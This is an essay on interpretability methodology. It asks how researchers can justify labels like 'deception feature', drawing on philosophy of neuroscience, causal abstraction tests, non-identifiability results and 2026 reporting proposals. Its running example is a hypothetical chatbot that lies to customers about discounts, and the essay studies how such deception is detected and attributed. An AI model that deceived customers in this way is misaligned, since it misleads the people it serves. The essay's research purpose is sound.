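The operationalisation problem is how to tell which capacity a task measures. In the stop-signal task, people prepare to press a key but have to hold back if a signal appears. In the Simon task, they may have to press a button on the left in response to something on the right. Researchers use both to measure "response inhibition", but the Simon task might equally measure how people choose between responses. Agreement between the tasks is hard to interpret unless researchers have already decided that both measure the same thing. One way to address this problem is to check whether the tasks use the same mechanism.

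That leads to the abstraction problem, because no two mechanisms are identical in every detail. A natural lodestone, a ceramic magnet and an electromagnet all attract iron, but each became magnetic in a different way. Whether they are the same kind of thing depends on how much detail an investigator ignores, which depends on what the investigator wants to explain.

The boundary problem is deciding what belongs to a mechanism and what is only background. An electromagnet needs a power supply to work, but someone still has to decide whether the supply is part of the magnet. Neuroscientists usually decide such questions by checking which parts affect performance on a task, which again raises the question of what the task measures.

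Francken and colleagues don't consider this circle vicious, because researchers need not return to the tasks they started with. They can use a rough idea of memory to find a mechanism, use the mechanism to design better tasks, and use those tasks to revise the idea. In a later preprint, *How to build a cognitive ontology*, Francken (2025) expects a similar process that starts from tasks to produce narrower, more context-dependent concepts. The process partly answers Sullivan, since stability can be a result of research as well as a condition for it. But it requires researchers to keep revising their terms and questioning what their tasks, such as mazes, measure.

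### What carries over to neural networks?

The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers who explain AI systems piece by piece don't learn how a system works as a whole, and that safety depends on knowing this. They recommend that AI researchers adopt the coordinated strategies that life scientists use to discover mechanisms. Sullivan's evidence suggests that this coordination is the hardest part to copy, since the brain sciences often lack it.

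Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that philosophers should help the field to clarify its concepts and assess its methods. One of the problems they discuss is how to divide a network into parts. All three problems from cognitive neuroscience have counterparts here:

| Problem | Question about a neural network |
|---|---|
| Operationalisation | Do lies told on instruction and denials of a trained secret measure the same capacity to deceive? |
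| Abstraction | Are a head with an induction score of 0.35 and one with a score of 0.95 the same kind of head? |
| Boundary | Does a feed-forward network that affects copying more than the induction head beside it belong to the induction mechanism? |

The idea of a mechanism sketch applies very differently to networks than to brains. Neuroscientists often have a functional analysis but lack the structural details. An interpretability researcher with access to a model has every weight, can record every activation, and can rerun the same prompt with many different edits. Yet the researcher can print the complete direction for feature 4217 and still have no idea what it is for. The researcher has the details that Piccinini and Craver wanted to add from the start, but lacks a functional description that fits them.

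This makes shared reference the main obstacle. In brain research, two explanations might fail to join because researchers lack data about neurons, which better instruments could supply. In a network, more measurements of feature 4217 won't help if researchers haven't settled what "deception" refers to. The network's parts are also less certain than a hippocampus, because a different SAE may divide the same activations into different features.

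### A formal test of whether a step matches a component

Researchers can use the theory of causal abstraction to test whether a step in a functional analysis corresponds to a particular component. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the matching change in the network. Geiger and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021).

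Take an invented network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. According to one functional analysis, it first computes the sum S = a + b and then adds c. A researcher thinks that component h carries S. To test this, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base of 1, 2, 3 (total 6) and a source of 4, 6, 5 (total 15). An interchange intervention copies the activation of h from the source run into the base run. If h carries S, the base run now has the source's S, which is 10, and its own c, which is 3, so the network should answer 13. Other hypotheses about h predict other answers:

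| What h carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| a + b | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| a only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| b only | 1 + 6 + 3 = 10 |
| the final total | 15 |
| nothing the network uses | 6 |

The researcher repeats this for many pairs of inputs and checks each time whether

network(base, with h from source) = algorithm(base, with S from source)

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the two sides are equal. This test is more demanding than ordinary activation patching because the algorithm has to predict the exact answer for every pair. In activation patching, researchers often check only whether the answer moves in the expected direction. Geiger and colleagues tested models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They found that a model based on BERT matched parts of a logical algorithm for this task, while a simpler model did not.

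A researcher could set up a similar test for "deception". Suppose that a shop's chatbot has to say whether there is a discount. An invented analysis gives it two variables, the truth (discount or no discount) and a switch (honest or lying). When the switch is set to honest, the chatbot states the truth, and when it is set to lying, it states the opposite. In the base run there is a discount and the chatbot honestly answers "yes". The researcher copies feature 4217 from two different source runs, in both of which the chatbot lies:

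| What feature 4217 carries | Source: a discount, chatbot says "no" | Source: no discount, chatbot says "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| whether to lie | no | no |
| whether there is a discount | yes | no |
| the answer to give | no | yes |
| nothing relevant | yes | yes |

If the analysis is right, two interventions can distinguish the hypotheses, because each predicts a different pair of answers. Two "no" answers would be good evidence that the feature carries the switch, but two "yes" answers would be harder to interpret, because other components might still be responding to an instruction to be honest.

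Even a perfect result would not show that the switch should be called "deception", because it might only register an instruction to say the opposite. Causal abstraction tests the connection between a component and a variable in an algorithm. The connection between that variable and the construct depends on which situations the researcher chose as examples of deception, which is the operationalisation problem again. The addition example avoids this problem because S is defined as a + b.

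### When several explanations pass

A further limit of causal abstraction is that it can support two different accounts of the same network, even when nobody disputes what the terms mean. Suppose the network that adds three numbers has three hidden activations that hold a, b and c, and an output that adds them all at once. A researcher who believes the network adds a and b first can treat the first two activations together as h. Copying them from the source run into the base run gives 4 + 6 + 3 = 13, as predicted. Another researcher, who believes the network adds b and c first, copies the last two activations instead. That analysis predicts 1 + (6 + 5) = 12, and the network outputs 12.

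Both analyses score 100% on every pair of inputs, even though they give incompatible orders for the network's additions. Both orders are wrong, because the network never adds two of the numbers before the third.

Requiring each sum to correspond to a single direction doesn't help. The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) tracks a + b. Swapping only the component along this direction changes the base run's activations from (1, 2, 3) to (4.5, 5.5, 3), which still add up to 13. The direction (0, 0.71, 0.71) works equally well for b + c, though it is 60 degrees from the first direction.

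Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated this problem in networks trained on Boolean functions, which map true-or-false inputs to a true-or-false output. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list and test every candidate explanation. The team examined two common strategies. In the first, which corresponds to component-first naming, researchers find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret it. In the second, which corresponds to concept-first naming, they start with an algorithm and search the activations for a match.

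Neither strategy produced a unique explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and even a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. Several algorithms could also match the same network, sometimes with more than one part of its activation space matching the same algorithm. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the available evidence fits only one value of it. These explanations were not identifiable by the usual tests of mechanistic interpretability.

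It isn't clear how common this is in large language models. A larger network has far more components that might match an algorithm by accident, but it also has more behaviour that a correct explanation must account for. Nobody can list all the candidates for a model with billions of weights, so a researcher who finds one explanation that passes usually won't know how many others would too.

Sullivan worries that laboratories use one term for several capacities. The addition example shows a further problem. Everyone agrees about the task and about what a + b means, but the test can't establish that the network computes a + b as a separate step. Joining a functional label to a mechanism therefore requires stable constructs, but they aren't sufficient.

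Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be the only one if it predicts what a model will do and allows people to control it. An engineer who wants a chatbot to stop lying about discounts can use any explanation that leads to edits that work on new conversations. But an auditor who reports that the chatbot chose to deceive a customer is making a claim about which steps took place, and so has to test rival explanations as well. In the addition example, a researcher who tested only one order of adding would have had a perfect score and no reason to doubt it.

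## What would make labels more stable?

Sullivan objected that laboratories use one term for different capacities, so nobody can combine their explanations. She also proposed a remedy, and in 2026 interpretability researchers published several of their own. Some would change how laboratories work together, and others what a researcher has to write down before using a name such as "deception feature".

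### Coordination between laboratories

Sullivan proposes that laboratories work together to reach the agreement they lack on definitions and tasks, and keep revising it. Researchers would ask which cases a term covers and which experiments produce them, then use the results to change the experiments or the boundaries of the term. She argues that people with different training must stay involved in this work. For example, researchers trained in cognitive psychology helped uncover the non-spatial part of the water maze task.

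Sullivan (2021), in *Understanding stability in cognitive neuroscience through Hacking's lens*, describes two groups that have tried to coordinate in practice. In the first, laboratories test mice on identical touchscreens and can use the same images, timing and analysis. More than 300 research groups were using this system by December 2020. In the second, 22 laboratories study decision-making with a single task, in which a mouse turns a small steering wheel, and each laboratory records from different parts of the brain. Larger government-backed programmes had also agreed on constructs, but Sullivan thinks they lacked the infrastructure to put the agreement into practice, and she saw no major advances from them by 2021.

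But she also points out that laboratories partly create the capacities they study, since no mouse outside a laboratory uses a touchscreen. Several well-coordinated groups could each end up with stable categories unrelated to those of the other groups.

Interpretability researchers can achieve much of this standardisation with little effort. Two groups can download the same model, prompts and SAE, whereas animal labs also have to control for how technicians handle the animals. This works only for models whose weights are public, which excludes Claude. It also improves reliability more than validity. If everyone downloads the same SAE, everyone will mean the same thing by "feature 4217", even if that feature is an accident of one training run. A shared collection would therefore need several SAEs trained from different random seeds.

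Shared downloads can't settle what "deception" means, such as whether a card trick counts or whether two sets of lies test the same capacity. But researchers could at least run every deception probe and every "deception" feature on one public set of replies and publish the scores. That would provide the comparison between methods that Campbell and Fiske call for, though it would require some computing and a long argument about which replies to include.

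### Writing down the assumptions

An identification assumption is a condition that has to hold for a result to support the causal claim a researcher draws from it. In activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch doesn't open a route that the model never normally uses. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether ten papers stated assumptions of this kind. The ten included Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude 3 Sonnet and Huang and colleagues' tests of neuron labels. The audit coded four dimensions:

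| Does the paper... | Fully | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| state a causal claim in the abstract, and what supports it? | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| state its identification assumptions in the main text? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| include a test that could refute them? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| keep good scores separate from the assumptions behind a causal claim? | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The eight abstracts in the first row only implied a causal claim. The last row covers what Lin and Liu call validation metric substitution, where a paper reports a good score, such as one for how interpretable its features are, as though it established what causes the behaviour. The two papers that avoided this both aimed to show that such scores can mislead.

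Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts don't show how common these omissions are. A follow-up on 30 papers used two coders, who read only titles, abstracts and publication details. They therefore couldn't see whether a paper had a dedicated assumptions section, though Lin and Liu treat the absence of one in all 30 as their most robust result. The finding for the original ten is better supported because the coder also searched the main text.

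Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. The main text would list the assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For a "deception" feature, the list would include the assumption that the dictionary's features match the model's own units. The earlier SAE papers relied on this assumption without stating it, and Leask and colleagues later produced evidence against it.

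This remedy adds about a page to each paper, and Lin and Liu admit that the page could become boilerplate. For labels, a bigger weakness is that the rule applies only to causal claims, so authors can avoid it by describing their results in neutral terms. "Deception feature" contains no causal verb, but readers still take it to mean that the feature has something to do with the model's lies.

### Naming the quantity

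A researcher can make a label more stable by saying which quantity it summarises. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) borrow the statistical term "estimand" for the quantity that would answer the researcher's question if it could be computed exactly. They sort estimands into three levels: which things occur together, what changes when someone intervenes, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

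Suppose that feature 4217 is active in 40% of a chatbot's conversations. The chatbot lies in 60% of those and in 10% of the others, which makes 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30% overall. A researcher then sets the feature to zero in every conversation, and the rate falls to 28%. These invented results give two very different answers to the question of how strongly the feature is connected to lying:

- association: P(lie | active) − P(lie | inactive) = 60% − 10% = 50 points
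- intervention: P(lie) − P(lie | feature set to 0) = 30% − 28% = 2 points

The label "deception" fits either number. An auditor who wants to flag suspicious conversations needs the first, and an engineer who wants to stop the lying needs the second. Someone investigating a complaint needs to know whether the chatbot would have told this customer the truth if the feature had been inactive, which is a third-level question. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims very hard to verify. That seems too pessimistic for the simplest version, since a researcher can rerun the same conversation with one activation changed. The answer still depends on what the researcher holds fixed, and it applies only to that conversation.

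Even with the right estimand, several explanations may fit the evidence equally well. Joshi and colleagues call such a set an equivalence class. For example, "deception" and "secrecy" may both fit every text a researcher has tried. Adding a text in which a model openly refuses to answer could separate the two labels, because the model is withholding information without deceiving anyone.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Typical examples were a probing result described with a causal verb and a patching result described as "the circuit". The figure depends on how they ranked verbs such as "encodes", which researchers may use loosely. They attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

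Naming the estimand takes one sentence. It would have prevented some of the confusion over "in-context learning", because authors would have had to say which of the two measures they meant. But it doesn't make up for missing data, such as the honest contracts needed to distinguish lies from legal language.

### From causal relevance to causal role

An intervention effect shows that a component matters, and a functional name also says what the component does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make this gap one of five principles. They add a preliminary rule that every result depends on how researchers measured it. Applied to feature 4217, the principles are:

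1. Treat the choice of component as a hypothesis. Perhaps a group of features does the work, and 4217 is only part of it.
2. Separate information that is present from information the model uses.
3. Separate causal relevance from causal role. If changing the feature changes the lies, find out what it contributes to them.
4. Work out how the roles depend on each other, for instance whether another feature takes over when this one is missing.
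5. Look for what stays the same across training runs and conditions, and reconsider the choice of component in light of the answer.

The example for the third principle comes from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one of the brain regions involved in song disrupts the bird's singing at once, but if researchers destroy the region permanently, the singing recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed regions downstream, so the immediate effect was a poor guide to what the silenced region itself does.

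Hu and colleagues ask researchers to identify a component's role by stating which operation it performs and deriving predictions from that, including where and when an effect should appear and what should stay the same. Suppose setting feature 4217 to zero stops a chatbot from lying about a discount. If the feature helps the chatbot decide to lie, it should matter before the first word of the reply. If it helps keep a lie consistent, it should matter more when the customer asks a follow-up question. If it only helps the chatbot write negative sentences, removing it should also disrupt an honest "no".

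These principles overlap with Quirke's ladder of evidence, but they also cover how components work together and whether the researcher picked the right component. Of these proposals, they would affect labels most directly, but they also require the most work, since each step may need its own experiments. Hu and colleagues set no thresholds and accept that a single study may cover only some of the steps, so two laboratories could follow all five principles and still disagree about whether a label had passed.

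### Checking claims after publication

Some disagreements appear only when someone compares finished papers. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a neural network. A third study found that both explanations were partly right, but could not be compared because the studies had used different methods.

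Lan and colleagues propose a public website where researchers can post replications, failures and objections at any time. Users would turn the lessons from these posts into guidelines that anyone can challenge with new evidence. Software would also record which claims depend on others. If someone showed that an attention head had the wrong label, people following any claim that relied on the label would get a warning. At present, the correction might appear only in a forum thread or the appendix of another paper.

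They illustrate an audit with an imaginary study of a medical model that labels patients "urgent" or "non urgent". The study counts a component as important if patching it raises the probability of "urgent". Suppose a patch raises the probabilities of both "urgent" and "non urgent" from 0.2 to 0.4, at the expense of all other words. The score has doubled, although the model doesn't favour "urgent" over "non urgent" any more than before. An auditor who compares the two labels directly would catch this.

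Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the website has no users yet. Checking other people's work takes time and earns little credit, but they hope that public reviewing records will come to count in a researcher's favour. This proposal won't fix anything until many people take part, whereas a single author can already list assumptions or name an estimand.

### Rewriting "deception feature"

A researcher who followed these proposals would replace the two words "deception feature" with something like this:

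| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Component | Feature 4217 of one named dictionary, trained on layer 16 of one named version of the chatbot |
| Input range | The chatbot's own replies, in English, to customers who ask about a discount that it knows exists |
| Expected activity | Active in at least 80% of replies that deny the discount and at most 10% of replies that reveal it |
| Expected effect of intervention | Setting the feature to its level in a matching honest reply turns at least half of the lies into honest answers, while equally large changes to unrelated features turn at most 5% |
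| Nearest rival label | "Withholding information", which also predicts activity when the chatbot openly declines to discuss discounts |
| Result that would withdraw the name | The feature is active in more than 40% of open refusals, or either prediction above fails |

The thresholds are invented, and a researcher would have to justify them and set them before collecting results. McCann's discrimination scoring is one way to find the rival because it compares a feature with others that respond to similar texts.

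Suppose the researcher tests 100 replies of each kind. The feature is active in 84 of the lies, 6 of the honest replies and 71 of the open refusals. The intervention turns 58 of the lies into honest answers, compared with 3 for the unrelated features. If the researcher had tested only the bare label, they would probably have reported a success, because the feature detects lies and helps cause them. But its activity in the open refusals shows that the label is wrong, or at least too narrow.

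"Withholding information" fits all of these results, but the researcher now needs to test it against a new rival label in new conversations. The honest replies all said yes to the customer, so the feature might be active whenever the chatbot says no. Conversations in which there really is no discount would distinguish the two labels.

Nobody could write out the full claim for each of the 34 million features in a large dictionary, and a one-word nickname is good enough for browsing. The full claim is needed when someone wants to use a feature as evidence, which matches Messick's view that each use of a score needs its own argument. A label whose stated input range leaves out Serbian conversations and lies on other subjects would be a poor basis for claims about either.

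### When methods disagree

If a deception probe and feature 4217 classify many of the same replies differently, and random error in the two measures can't explain the difference, the researcher can split the label, narrow it to one method, move it to another level, or drop it.

Splitting a label makes sense when each method picks out something real that the other misses. The best evidence is a result like Yin and Steinhardt's, in which each measure of in-context learning depended mainly on its own set of heads. "Deception" might split into false statements about the world and denials about oneself, since the Apollo probe did well on the first and badly on a model's denials of a secret. But this is only half of the evidence needed, because nobody has shown that the two kinds of lie depend on different components. If researchers didn't require both halves, every new test could produce a new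 name for the same thing.

A narrower label is safer, and often the only one the evidence supports. "Previous-token head in sentences about giving" could be true of a head for which "previous-token head" is misleading. A label such as "instructed lies about trivia, as read by this probe" is probably accurate too, but an auditor can't use it for much beyond detecting those lies.

Moving the label to a larger unit makes sense when individual components change but the larger unit stays the same. Gerasimov and colleagues' reproducible subspaces are one candidate. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes while different components carried it out, so the label belongs to the algorithm rather than to any one head. Joshi and colleagues add that two probes can find different directions because each captures part of a concept that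 takes up several dimensions. They also think the right level depends on the task, since a subspace may be enough for steering but editing a single piece of knowledge requires its individual elements. Whatever the task, a labelled subspace should at least do better than random subspaces of the same size.

Researchers should drop a label when it predicts no better than its nearest rival, or when an equally good label turns up in a network with random weights. They can still study the feature by referring to it by its number. Dropping the label may lose a useful lead if the test was too small to detect a real effect, so they should publish the failed test along with the decision.

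Sometimes a broader name works better than any of these. The "negative name mover" head became a "copy suppression" head because it did the same thing in many other kinds of text. Sullivan describes a similar division in neuroscience between researchers who want broader terms, such as "sensory-motor integration", to fit what brain areas do, and those who want tasks that isolate narrower processes.

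### Could researchers fix the terms too early?

If the field had adopted "negative name mover" as a standard category, with a standard test made of sentences about two people, every laboratory could have confirmed the label. Researchers would then have had less reason to look at ordinary web text, where McDougall and colleagues found the more general behaviour.

Lan and colleagues answer the objection that interpretability is too young for standards by arguing that the guidelines would be minimal and open to revision, and that waiting would leave a larger and more varied literature to organise later. This is convincing for reporting rules, because requiring authors to name the layer, the test texts and the nearest rival doesn't commit anyone to a particular list of concepts, and it makes a bad category easier to find. The argument is much less convincing for an official definition of "deception",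 because researchers still don't know whether the lies they study have a common cause. A shared definition would still be useful as a dated version that later work can replace, provided that researchers state which version they used.

### The judgment that remains

Lan and colleagues list reliance on subjective human scoring as a warning sign, because people score inconsistently. The blog post *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* argues that every method requires human judgment. Someone has to decide what counts as truthful before anyone can ask whether an attention head makes a model truthful, and causal inference does not help with that decision. The post compares this to asking whether obesity causes death, which has no definite answer until someone specifies how a person's weight is changed, since different ways may have different effects.

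More mathematics doesn't remove the problem. The post cites a result that researchers can match any network to any algorithm if nothing limits how they do the matching. They therefore have to restrict which matches they allow, and the post argues that only a person looking at examples can judge whether the restriction is sensible.

The post recommends defining each concept in ordinary language, having a language model apply the definition, and having people check the results example by example. Researchers should then publish the definition and the checks, which the post describes as more valuable than the code. Someone who disagrees with the judgment could then go through a hundred examples and propose a better definition. However, a language model can apply a poor definition consistently and still be wrong.

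The two positions are compatible if researchers measure how far the judges agree, because shared written rules don't guarantee agreement. In Lin and Liu's follow-up, two coders used the same rules but agreed on only 57% of the papers about how well each disclosed its assumptions. Cohen's kappa was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which implies that they would have agreed on about 42% by chance. Much of the disagreement was over whether an informal remark about limitations counts as partly stating an assumption. People who have to decide whether a chatbot's evasive answer counts as deception will face similar borderline cases. If they publish the answers they disagreed on, other laboratories can see where the definition needs work.
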